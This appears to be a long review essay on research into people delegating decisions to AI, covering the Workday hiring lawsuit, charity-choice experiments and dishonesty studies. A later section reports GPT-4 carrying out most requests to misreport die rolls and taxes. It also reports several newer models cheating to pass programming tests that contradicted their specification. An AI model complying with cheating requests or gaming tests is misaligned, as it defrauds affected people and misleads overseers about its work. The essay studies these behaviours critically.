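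In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the main part of the case go ahead. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, where a hiring practice unjustifiably harms a protected group even if nobody intended it to. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that she rejected the idea that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

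Judge Lin's reasoning resembles the distinction between Ben and the die. According to the complaint, Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. If it had only applied the employers' criteria mechanically, it would have been a tool. She also found no distinction in federal discrimination law between delegating a task to an automated agent and delegating it to a human one.

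One difficulty is that an agent normally acts under somebody's control, but employers can't see how Workday's software ranks applicants. Chang answers that employers still have the right to control it, since they can change its settings, audit its results, overrule it or cancel the contract. The law treats someone with such rights as in control even if they rarely use them. On this view, a company that sells a database without scoring anyone would not be responsible for its customers' hiring decisions, because it has no influence on who is rejected.

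A court could hold Workday responsible without excusing the employers. The participants in the bank studies had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, but a court can hold two companies fully liable for the same harm. In June 2026, Judge Lin held that, under California law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable too, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.

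None of these rulings establishes that Workday discriminated against anyone, and the company denies it. In a filing on November 10, 2026, it described itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also asked Judge Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the case to claim age discrimination. It argued that the applicants' situations are not comparable because every employer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

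The judge had not ruled on that request by mid-November, and plans to hear arguments in March about whether the applicants can sue as a class. If Workday wins, they could still bring individual cases. But *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in September the applicants told the court such cases would be unrealistically expensive and complex. A software company could then be legally responsible for its part in rejecting thousands of people and still rarely be sued for it.

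## Do people hand decisions to machines more readily than to other people?

People usually hand decisions to machines more readily than to other people, although most would rather decide for themselves. This is surprising because someone who delegates only to escape blame should prefer to delegate to a person. In the bank studies, participants gave an employee more of the responsibility for a mistake when the employee's teammate was an AI than when it was a colleague.

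### A choice between two charities

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments in which 5,639 participants had to decide which of two charities would receive a donation. By default, the researchers would give $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net for one child. Participants could instead have them give $7 to Helen Keller International, enough for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Malaria and vitamin A deficiency both kill young children, and the charity evaluator GiveWell had rated both charities among the best. The researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

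Before choosing a charity, some participants could delegate the decision only to an AI, and the rest only to another participant. People who delegated would never find out which charity got the money. Their own pay didn't depend on the choice, so all they could gain by delegating was relief from the decision or, if they trusted the delegate, a better donation. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes how people sometimes use AI to be dishonest on their behalf, but dishonesty would have earned these participants nothing.

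If someone delegated to another participant, the researchers picked one at random and copied that person's behaviour. The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated the same kind of people who served as human delegates. The researchers told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. Any difference in how often people delegated to the AI and to another participant must therefore have come from what they imagined about the AI.

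The first experiment had 800 participants, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Of those who could delegate to the AI, 17% did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person. In the second experiment, which used representative samples of Germans and Americans, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. The gap did not differ significantly by country, age, gender or ethnicity. In both experiments, most participants decided for themselves even when they could delegate to the AI.

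People might have avoided delegating to another participant because they didn't want to burden a stranger with a painful choice. To check this, Hüholt and Szech ran another experiment with 592 Americans. Some read, in red type, that the other participant had already decided and wouldn't have to do anything more. Of this group, 11.6% delegated, almost the same as the 11% who delegated to a person when there was no such message. When the option was the AI, 18.6% delegated.

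Saving effort can't easily explain the gap either, because delegating to a person saved just as much effort as delegating to the AI. In Bao and colleagues' model, people compare their confidence in the delegate with their confidence in themselves, and may also like or dislike delegating for its own sake. Hüholt and Szech assigned the delegates at random, so the two groups should have been equally confident in themselves. In that model, the gap means that either people thought the AI would choose better than a stranger, or they were more comfortable leaving the choice to an AI.

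The comparison might have come out differently with a better-informed human delegate. Hüholt and Szech argue that expertise matters less in a moral dilemma, where there may be no right answer. But some participants said they chose a charity because of how many people malaria kills, or how much it costs each charity to save a life. Someone who studies charities for a living would know more about both than a randomly chosen student. Similarly, a manager who doesn't want to choose whom to lay off can usually find a colleague who knows the staff better than a stranger would.

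### Making the decision real

If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should delegate more when they have more of it to escape. In the second experiment, Hüholt and Szech therefore told some participants that their decision could determine a real donation, and others that it was purely hypothetical. These are the shares who delegated:

| Delegate | Real consequences | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
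| AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |

People delegated to the AI more often when the decision was real, as the researchers had expected, but they unexpectedly delegated to other people less often. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the overall rate of delegation was about 23% whether or not the decision was real.

Hüholt and Szech also report an odds ratio of 0.60, and write that delegation to AI was 40% less likely when the decision was hypothetical. The table shows a much smaller fall, from 29.7% to 25.9%, which is a reduction of about 13%. The 0.60 measures something else. The odds of delegating are the share of people who delegated divided by the share who didn't. For the AI, the hypothetical odds divided by the real odds are

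(25.9 / 74.1) ÷ (29.7 / 70.3) ≈ 0.83.

For another participant, they are

(20.7 / 79.3) ÷ (15.9 / 84.1) ≈ 1.38.

The reported odds ratio is the first of these numbers divided by the second (0.83 / 1.38 ≈ 0.60), so it compares how the two kinds of delegation changed. The change in delegation to people contributes more to the ratio than the change in delegation to AI, because the odds of delegating to people rose by 38%, whereas the real odds of delegating to the AI were only 21% higher than the hypothetical ones.

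This makes the evidence for the responsibility motive weaker than it looks from the odds ratio. Delegation to the AI rose by only 3.8 percentage points, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 28 if real consequences had no effect. The fall in delegation to people is even harder to reconcile with a general wish to escape responsibility. In earlier experiments, that wish seemed to lead people to pass unappealing choices to anyone who could take responsibility for them, so we might have expected participants to let a stranger decide about a real donation more often than about an imaginary one.

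Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel a duty to make a real moral decision themselves when the alternative is to let another person make it, but see AI as a different kind of procedure to which this duty doesn't apply. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

The real and hypothetical versions also differed in what participants had to do. In the real version, people who kept the decision had 20 seconds to choose a charity, and people who delegated skipped this step. In the hypothetical version, participants only said whether they would delegate. Delegating could therefore save people from thinking under time pressure only in the real version. This might explain why more people delegated to the AI in that version, but not why fewer people delegated to another participant, since the screens were the same for both delegates.

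Participants in both versions rated how much responsibility they wanted, how responsible they felt and how strong a moral duty they had to decide. Hüholt and Szech averaged the three answers on a scale from 1 to 5. People who delegated scored lower than people who decided for themselves, and the gap was larger when the delegate was an AI. From their figures, the average works out to 4.13 for people who could have used the AI but decided for themselves, and 3.13 for those who used it. With a human delegate, the averages were 3.97 and 3.21. The gap was larger with the AI mainly because people who turned down the AI scored higher than people who turned down a person. Those who delegated to the AI scored only 0.08 points lower than those who delegated to a person. People who wanted little responsibility in the first place may have been more likely to delegate, so we can't tell how much of either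 gap delegation caused.

### Do people talk themselves into trusting AI?

Someone who wants to avoid a decision may not want to admit it, even to herself, and may find it more comfortable to believe that the AI will choose better. Hüholt and Szech think this is one reason people delegate to AI so readily. Most people know little about how an AI would make a moral decision, so they can believe whatever suits them. Economists call this kind of convenient ambiguity "moral wiggle room". It's harder to believe that a randomly chosen stranger has unusually good judgment.

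To test the idea, Hüholt and Szech asked everyone in the second experiment, after they had decided, how far they agreed with three statements about AI's ability, such as "AI can make good moral decisions". Agreement was highest among people who could delegate a real decision to the AI, averaging 2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63 when the decision was hypothetical. People who could delegate only to another participant averaged 2.47, whether the decision was real or hypothetical.

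The difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each of the two AI groups, the one with the real decision would have the higher opinion of AI only about 55% of the time. All the averages were below 3, the middle of the scale, so even the group with the most reason to rate AI highly was, on average, slightly sceptical of it.

Participants also rated how far an AI can feel things such as compassion or guilt, and how well it can think and plan. When the AI was the delegate, ratings of its feelings were higher if the decision was real (1.83 compared with 1.70), but ratings of its thinking hardly changed. Hüholt and Szech see this as further evidence of self-deception. A lack of feeling is one of the main reasons people give for not trusting AI with moral decisions, so someone looking for an excuse to delegate would have most to gain from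 believing that AI can feel.

Since the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the real decision probably did raise their opinion of AI. This may have been because a higher opinion was convenient, or because people with a real decision thought harder about what an AI could do and sincerely concluded that it could do more than they had assumed. Those who delegated to the AI rated its ability at about 3.5 on average, compared with 2.4 for those who could have delegated to it but didn't. The people who delegated may have been justifying what they had just done, or they may have delegated because they already trusted AI. Future studies could ask for people's opinion of AI before they learn that they can delegate, and pay them for predicting its choices accurately, so that overrating it would cost them money.

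The reasons people gave are just as ambiguous. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person. Only 19% of the AI's delegators mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who chose a person. But few people had delegated, so it is more informative to look at the numbers behind these percentages:

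| Reason for delegating | To a person (27 of 400) | To the AI (68 of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| It would make a better decision | 1 | 30 |
| To hand over responsibility | 12 | 13 |
| The choice was difficult or they had no clear preference | 14 | 22 |
| They had too little information | 5 | 7 |

About 3% of the people in each group delegated and said they wanted to hand over responsibility. If we take their answers at face value, the AI attracted hardly any more people who wanted to escape responsibility than the stranger did. It mainly attracted people who thought it would choose better. Hüholt and Szech would reply that people who had talked themselves into trusting the AI would say the same thing. Both readings fit the numbers. The belief that the AI would choose better was unfounded, since it had learned to choose by copying other participants.

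In the second experiment, people picked their reasons from a list. Those who delegated to the AI were again more likely to say that the delegate would decide better, especially when the decision was real. But they were about as likely as those who delegated to a person to say they wanted to hand over responsibility, so the difference in the first experiment may have been due to chance, as one group had only 27 people. People also said they wanted to hand over responsibility more often when the decision was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech suspect that avoiding responsibility is easier to admit when nothing is at stake.

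Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (2025), isolated responsibility more directly. Their participants divided $10 between themselves and another person, and could involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35% did so, although it took them much longer, so they were probably not trying to save effort. A comparison group followed the same procedure with an ordinary computer program that people would not see as an agent. People who thought ChatGPT bore more responsibility for the payment were more likely to involve it. So were people who generally cared more about others, much like the considerate people in Gürdal and colleagues' experiment. However, participants could not choose to involve another person, so we can't tell whether they would have preferred a human to ChatGPT.

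### The risk of trusting a person

Some people may turn to AI because they are wary of other people rather than because they admire AI. In *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) report three studies in which people preferred to delegate to AI rather than to humans, especially when the decision involved losses. They connect this to social risk, the risk of depending on another person who may be careless or put their own interests first. A program may be wrong, but it has no reason to take advantage of anyone. In one study, showing people how the delegate reached its decisions made them more willing to delegate to a human but not to AI. We would expect this if people worry more about what a human delegate might be hiding.

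Social risk would also explain why people in Freundt and colleagues' experiment gave up twice as much money to avoid having a person choose for them as to avoid a coin toss. It explains less about the donations, because the other participant had nothing to gain from either charity and the person who delegated couldn't lose any of their own money.

Losses did not make AI more attractive in that experiment, either. Half of the students decided which of two donation vouchers to destroy, instead of which charity would receive money. Of these students, 16% delegated the decision to the AI, compared with 18% of those who chose which charity would receive money. Delegation to a person was higher among students who had to destroy a voucher (9%, or 18 people, compared with 4.5%, or 9 people), but the difference was not statistically significant. If anything, the gap between AI and people was narrower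 when the choice was more unpleasant. Worrying about losing one's own money to an untrustworthy person may be different from worrying about taking vitamins away from children.

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, ran two laboratory experiments with real money, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Each participant said separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the delegates performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

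This suggests that some apparent algorithm aversion is a desire to make one's own decisions. Suppose 30% of people would let an AI make a decision for them and 20% would let another person make it. A researcher who offers only the AI will find that 70% refuse it, and may conclude that they distrust machines, without learning that 80% would have refused a person.

### When only your own money or love life is at stake

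If people generally disliked or liked algorithms, we would expect to see it in choices that affect only themselves. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested this in three experiments with about 210 people each. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The researchers told them what results to expect from each, and whether they would delegate the decision or keep the final say.

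In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their income. The average answer was 3.75, not significantly different from the neutral 4. Profit mattered most, with the average rising from 2.57 when the algorithm's promised return was 3% to 4.97 when it was 21%. Having the final say over the algorithm's choice raised the average only from 3.49 to 3.99. In the second experiment, participants had a real £1 to invest. Profit mattered about as much as before, and having the final say made no significant difference.

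In the third experiment, people imagined that an expert or an algorithm would find them a date. They leaned slightly towards the human expert, with an average answer of 3.5, where higher numbers favoured the algorithm. Being able to turn down the algorithm's choice affected their answers more than its accuracy did. The average was 4.36 when people could turn down the choice and 2.66 when they couldn't. It was 4.19 when the algorithm was 95% accurate and 2.89 when it was 75% accurate.

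Participants therefore seem to have wanted control over the decisions that mattered to them. A bad date is harder to forget than a loss of a few pence, and people may think that nobody else can judge whom they would like. Similarly, respondents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* were often happy for an AI agent to do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say.

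These experiments may also help explain the donation results. When Schaap and colleagues told people what to expect from both the expert and the algorithm, most of the difference between humans and machines disappeared. Hüholt and Szech's participants had no such information and had to guess whether an AI or a stranger would choose better. But people who picked an investment adviser or a matchmaker weren't deciding for anyone else, so these experiments can't show whether an AI is better than a human at relieving people of responsibility for others.

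### Who would let AI choose whom to lay off?

The manager's two decisions differ in how unpleasant they are as well as in whom they affect. *Blame the Machine?* (Maasland and Weißmüller, 2022) tested whether unpleasantness alone makes people more willing to use an algorithm. In 2018, 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany were asked to imagine being a senior executive and predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. Some participants read that the company would promote engineers who scored above a threshold, while others read that it would dismiss those who scored below one. All of them could use an algorithm's predictions instead of their own, and more accurate predictions gave them a better chance of winning a gift voucher.

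Only 23% used the algorithm, with 25% using it for dismissals and 20.6% for promotions. The difference of 4.4 percentage points was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the true share could be as much as 14 points higher for dismissals, or about 5 points higher for promotions. The task may also not have been uncomfortable enough to make people want to escape it, because participants only predicted scores, the engineers were imaginary, and the threshold determined who lost their job.

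Practice with the algorithm made more difference. Half of the participants could first watch it make ten predictions and see how far off each one was. Of these, 14.6% went on to use it, compared with 29.7% of those who hadn't seen its mistakes, although it was about as accurate as people were. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect. If people use an algorithm partly because they overestimate it, they would be expected to use it less once they see how it performs, whether they overestimated it out of convenience or ignorance.

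Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to algorithms outweighed the wish to avoid blame. But their participants had no human colleague to delegate to, so the 77% who kept the decision may simply have wanted to make it themselves.

In Freisinger and Schneider's *Only a Coward hides behind AI?* (2021), participants imagined that a site was closing and that they had to decide which employees would lose their jobs. According to stol.it's *Forscherin ortet noch viel Lernbedarf bei KI Nutzung*, 58.5% of those responsible for the decision were willing to leave it to an AI, compared with 49.3% of those standing in for a sick colleague.

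FHV's *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026) describes the first group as people who make decisions for themselves, which could be misleading because both groups were deciding about other people's jobs. The experiment therefore doesn't compare deciding for oneself with deciding for others, and its result is not evidence against responsibility aversion. A person standing in for a colleague may think she has no right to pass the decision on again, or that her colleague would want her to make it personally. According to Hüholt and Szech, people interviewed by Freisinger and Schneider mostly explained their wish to delegate by saying it would relieve them of the burden of responsibility.

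It is unclear why so many more people would use AI in this experiment than in Maasland and Weißmüller's. Freisinger and Schneider described a system trained to make the best rational decision and asked people only whether they would use it. Maasland and Weißmüller's participants had to act on their answer and could lose a voucher if they trusted the wrong predictions. Neither experiment can show whether a manager would be more tempted to hand a decision to a program than to a colleague.

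To find out why someone might hand layoffs to an AI rather than a person, researchers could offer participants a choice between the two and prove to them that both decide equally well. If participants still preferred the AI, its ability could not be the reason. The researchers could then vary whether the employees learn who made the decision, to see how much of the preference comes from fear of blame. They could also have participants choose a delegate for a similar decision about their own job, to see whether they prefer the AI because others are affected or just like using one.

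### Why disapproval doesn't stop people from delegating

Hüholt and Szech's results seem to contradict earlier research. In experiments they review, people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine or war, even when the machine's decision turned out well. Observers in Gogoll and Uhl's experiment also rewarded people less for delegating to a machine. We might expect people with such views to delegate to AI less often than to other people.

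But observers and decision-makers often make different comparisons. Someone who would rather have a doctor than a program decide on a treatment is comparing the program with a person whose job is to decide. Hüholt and Szech's participants were comparing the machine first with themselves, and the only other person any of them could give the decision to was a stranger. A woman could consistently believe that she should make a moral decision herself, that an AI would be a poor substitute, and that a random stranger would be a worse one. She would tell a researcher that machines shouldn't make moral decisions, but if she couldn't face making one, she would sooner give it to an AI than to a stranger.

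A minority can also produce the difference. Suppose 80 out of 100 people would never let a machine make a moral decision. If 17 of the other 20 would let an AI decide, and seven of the 100 would let a stranger decide, delegation to AI would be more than twice as common as delegation to a stranger, even though most people disapproved of letting machines decide.

Finally, avoiding a hard choice spares the decision-maker effort or discomfort, but observers don't share that benefit and may object. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports that lenders in a loan game were more willing to let an algorithm decide about a loan than to let another person decide. Yet borrowers were less likely to repay after the lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm, although the money at stake was the same. They explained that the lender had put in too little effort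 and hadn't been involved enough.

People affected by a decision don't always object to AI, however. In a second experiment, Freisinger and Schneider asked participants whether they would accept a layoff decision from a human or an AI, and found no general preference for humans. stol.it reports that 36% accepted the AI's decisions, and some thought an AI would be fairer. But 56% of those interviewed called such decisions heartless, and people expected a human who decides about layoffs to take personal responsibility. An employee may therefore trust a program to compile a fair layoff list and still think less of a manager who lets it decide.

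## Do people act more selfishly or dishonestly through a machine?

People cheat far more often when they can set a goal for a machine than when they have to lie themselves. But when they write instructions in ordinary language, they ask for about as much cheating from a person as from a machine. So how people give the instruction may matter more than whether a person or a machine receives it.

The people who let an AI choose between two charities had nothing to gain. It would be more worrying if people used machines to profit at someone else's expense. Many people who could get away with a small lie don't tell it, because they would think less of themselves or fear that others would. Economists call this discomfort a moral cost. If a machine seems to take over some of the responsibility, we would expect the moral cost to fall and people to do things through the machine that they wouldn't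 do themselves.

### Reporting a die roll

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a task used in hundreds of studies. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one. They earned one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

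In the first experiment, some of the 597 American participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to let a program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 1. Others chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from, which was either honest, sometimes exaggerated, or all sixes. A third group set a seven-point dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

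| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | about 75% |
| By choosing its training data | about 50% |
| By setting its goal on a dial | about 15% |

The second experiment had 801 participants, and those in the last three groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of how they had to instruct the program. The shares who were honest were almost the same as in the first experiment, but the second experiment's shares include only people who chose to delegate.

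People don't seem to have chosen the program in order to cheat, which is surprising if they use machines to escape responsibility for cheating. Many of them did cheat once they were using it, however. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when they could give a vaguer instruction, but they didn't. Dishonest people didn't seek out the machine either. With the rules, about 25 in 100 people cheated when everyone had to delegate, and 53 in 100 chose to delegate when it was optional. If those 53 had included all 25 potential cheats, nearly half of them would have cheated, but only about a quarter did.

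The 95% figure may overstate people's honesty. The rolls appeared on a screen, so participants could guess that the researchers would catch any false report, and people are usually more honest in this version of the task than when they roll a die in private. A participant who turned the dial towards profit had not stated anything false, and she may have felt less dishonest or just less likely to be caught.

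### What a vague instruction leaves unsaid

Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit without asking for a lie. Someone who writes a rule that reports every 1 as a 6 has to spell out the lie, but someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" can tell herself that she only wanted a good result and the program chose how to get it. Similarly, the manager might tell a program to save as much as possible on wages. If it then picks the oldest and best-paid employees to dismiss, she gets a result she wouldn't have dared to ask for.

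Vagueness can't fully explain the drop in honesty, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who wrote rules, which the researchers had not expected. To cheat, these participants had to spell out the lie, but they did so only once, before seeing any rolls, and never had to type a false report while looking at a die that showed a different number.

The dial also makes it easy for people to be counted as dishonest, because only one of its seven settings was fully honest. People weren't choosing at random, since more than a quarter chose the maximum-profit end, about twice as many as chance would produce. But the share who were honest, 15%, was close to the 14% or so that random choices would have produced. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

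In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues found that people asked for just as much cheating when they could preview what the program would report as when they couldn't. They were testing whether people cheat because they don't know exactly what the machine will do. The study gave 788 people the same kind of dial and let half of them preview the program's report at each setting. Those people tried between seven and eight settings on average, and the preview made them better at predicting what the program would report.

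Changing the labels worked better. When the dial's ends were labeled "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", 11% of participants chose the fully honest setting and 31% chose the most dishonest one. When they were labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", 30% chose the honest setting and 20% the most dishonest one. People seem to have relied more on an innocent description of what they were doing than on not knowing what it was.

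Some participants may have sincerely thought that choosing a high profit setting was innocent. In a paid experiment, people can take a setting for maximum profit as permission to use it, and participants did rate high settings as more acceptable when the label mentioned profit. If so, the results with the dial overstate how many people are willing to cheat. But misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, since 70% of participants still asked for at least some false reports when the label called this cheating.

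It is also unclear whether delegating made people feel less guilty. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern. Engelmann and colleagues' participants felt little guilt under any of the labels. The researchers therefore infer moral discomfort from how participants behaved.

### Asking a person instead

People can also give vague instructions to other people, so Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions for both a human assistant and a language model, and to report some rolls themselves. Going by what participants said they had wanted, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about as many as with the rules and far fewer than with the dial. Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from the language model than from the human assistant.

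A second task resembled a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a human assistant to declare 85% of their income and a machine to declare 83%. This difference was statistically significant but small. The researchers left out about a quarter of the original 993 participants because those participants gave instructions that made no sense.

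Human and machine assistants differed much more in what they did than in the instructions they received. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as assistants and paid them a bonus for reporting what the instructor had wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the human assistants carried out 42% of the requests to cheat as much as possible in the die-roll task, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%.

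Machines could therefore increase cheating even if people didn't ask for more of it. Of the 390 participants, 55 asked the machine to cheat as much as possible. At these rates, GPT-4 would have carried out about 51 of their requests and human assistants about 23. A dishonest manager who needs a colleague's help has to find someone willing and risks disapproval when she asks. She may avoid both problems by using a program instead.

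Köbis and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding warnings to the models' instructions. General reminders about honesty had little effect on most models. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best, but only when it came at the end of the user's own request, and a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add it.

These models date from 2023 and 2024. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports tests of seven newer ones on programming tasks. The researchers told each model to follow a specification and that its work would be accepted when all tests passed, but one test contradicted the specification. Five of the models cheated to pass the tests in 88% of comparable runs, while the other two, both Claude models, followed the specification. When the researchers added a sentence that made the priority clear, none of the models cheated in 280 runs.

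No human stood to profit in those tests, so they can't show whether people would exploit such behaviour. But they show that someone who gives a machine a vague goal can get a dishonest result without asking for it, and that adding one sentence to the instructions may be enough to prevent it. A user who knows this and leaves the sentence out has a weaker excuse than a user who doesn't know.

People can also get dishonest help without giving any instructions, by choosing a dishonest assistant. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, participants picked an assistant after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest assistants, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

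Even so, after trying all three methods, 74% of participants in both the die-roll and tax tasks said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* suggests that people should always have the option of doing a task themselves. That would respect their wish to decide, and since 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest, it might also reduce cheating.

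### Sending less money through ChatGPT

Selfishness is less clearly wrong than lying, because people are allowed to keep money that a researcher gives them. In Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment, participants who involved ChatGPT in dividing their $10 gave the recipient significantly less than the comparison group, which had a plain computer program instead. ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude from the difference between the groups that people were more selfish because they could treat ChatGPT as partly responsible.

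Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, and Tontrup and Sprigman report that people who generally cared more about others involved it more often. Suppose that caring people normally give $5 and selfish people $1. If seven out of ten people who use ChatGPT are caring, but only five out of ten of the others are, the ChatGPT users should give $3.80 on average and the others $3. If the ChatGPT users give less than the others instead, their general character can't be the reason.

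But their mood or plans might be. A caring person who has already decided to keep $8 this time has more guilt to escape than one who is going to share equally, so she has more reason to involve ChatGPT. Her selfishness would then lead her to use the machine, rather than result from using it. To rule this out, researchers could randomly offer people either ChatGPT or the plain program, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who turned the offer down. A difference between the whole groups couldn't come from who chose to accept.

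### Sharing a decision with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel ran an experiment with 399 people in Jena. Some decided alone whether they and a recipient would get €10 each, or they would get €12 and the recipient €2. Others shared the decision with a second person, who would earn the same as they did, and the unequal split happened only if both chose it. In a third version, a computer made the second person's choice, but that person still received the money. Participants felt no less responsible or guilty when they shared the decision with a computer than when they shared it with a person.

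People who shared the decision with another person rated their responsibility for the outcome 14 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who decided alone. Replacing the other person's choice with a computer's lowered the rating by another 2 points, which was not significant. Guilt differed by 1 point between people with a human partner and people with a computer partner, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of about 10 points either way. People chose the unequal split most often with a human partner, less often with a computer and least often alone, but none of these differences was significant.

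The experiment may have been poorly suited to finding an effect on choices, since even sharing the decision with a human didn't make people significantly more selfish. In an earlier experiment that Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, 65% of people chose selfishly when they shared the decision with another person, compared with 26% when they decided alone.

A more important difference is what the researchers compared. Köbis and colleagues found their largest effects when they compared people who used a machine with people who acted for themselves, while Kirchkamp and Strobel's null result comes from comparing a machine with another person. Compared with deciding alone, Kirchkamp and Strobel's computer version lowered responsibility by about 16 points. And when Köbis and colleagues compared a machine with a human assistant, they too found no significant difference in the die-roll task and only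 a small one in the tax task. On this reading, the experiments largely agree that a machine can provide an excuse, but not a much better one than a person would.

Participants in Jena also could not easily misunderstand the choice in a way that suited them. They saw what each option would pay, and anyone who wanted an equal split could guarantee it. They knew that the computer chose the unequal split as often as people had in an earlier session. Kirchkamp and Strobel call this a "very small manipulation". Their computer was probably closer to Tontrup and Sprigman's plain program than to ChatGPT, so participants may not have thought it could be responsible.

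Köbis and colleagues let people set the dial only for machines. A further study could offer the same dial for a human assistant, since a manager can also tell an employee to maximise profit without asking how. If people cheated as much with the human assistant, we could attribute the cheating to the dial rather than the machine.

### One person among a hundred

People can also influence a machine without instructing it, because it may learn from what they do. In *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval asked whether people set a worse example for a machine when theirs is only one of many it learns from. The details here come from a 2022 draft, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*.

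Participants worked in pairs, and both members earned points by finding sequences of digits. One of them then made 30 choices about how to divide points between the two. Many of these offered one option that was better for the person choosing and another that was better for the partner. An algorithm learned from the choices and made a 31st, which determined half of the pair's earnings. The researchers varied how much of the algorithm's training data came from the participant. These are the shares of selfish choices when the two people's interests conflicted:

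| The participant's choices made up | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| All the data for an algorithm deciding for their own pair | 66% |
| All the data for an algorithm deciding for another pair | 69% |
| Half the data for an algorithm deciding for both pairs | 80% |
| 1% of the data for an algorithm deciding for their own pair | 80% |

People who trained an algorithm for another pair (second row) were hardly more selfish than those in the first row, even though their choices couldn't affect their own later earnings. They were still fully responsible for what the algorithm did to somebody else. This rules out the explanation that participants who supply only 1% of the data feel just as responsible, but take more now to make up for having little influence on what the algorithm will pay them later.

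Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people were more selfish because they felt less responsible for the algorithm. If so, that feeling extended to choices for which they were still entirely responsible. The researchers also carried out one of each participant's 30 choices, picked at random, so a selfish choice could directly cost the partner money, even if it barely affected the algorithm.

Whether people shared responsibility seems to have mattered more than how much of it they had. People who supplied half the data were as selfish as those who supplied 1%. If the wish to be fair faded in proportion to a person's influence, we would expect people who supplied half to fall between those with sole responsibility and those who supplied 1%. However, each version had only 29 to 34 people making choices, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

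An algorithm made the final choice in every version, so the experiment doesn't show whether involving a machine makes people more selfish. They might have behaved the same way if a committee had studied their choices. But companies routinely train algorithms on data from many people, which gives each person an excuse. If the manager's past layoffs are among thousands that a program learns from, she may take less care to set a good example, even though somebody still lost a job in each of them.

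### Treating people worse because they used a machine

A machine can also make people more selfish when someone else is using it. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five games about fairness, trust and cooperation. In some versions, one player could let ChatGPT decide for her. She still received the winnings, so treating ChatGPT badly meant taking money from a real person.

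Players treated another person worse when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for her. Of these players, 62% trusted ChatGPT with money, compared with 74% who trusted a human. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player can gain by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, 49% cooperated with ChatGPT and 56% with a human. When proposing how to divide 10 units of money, players offered 4.5 units to ChatGPT and 4.8 to a human.

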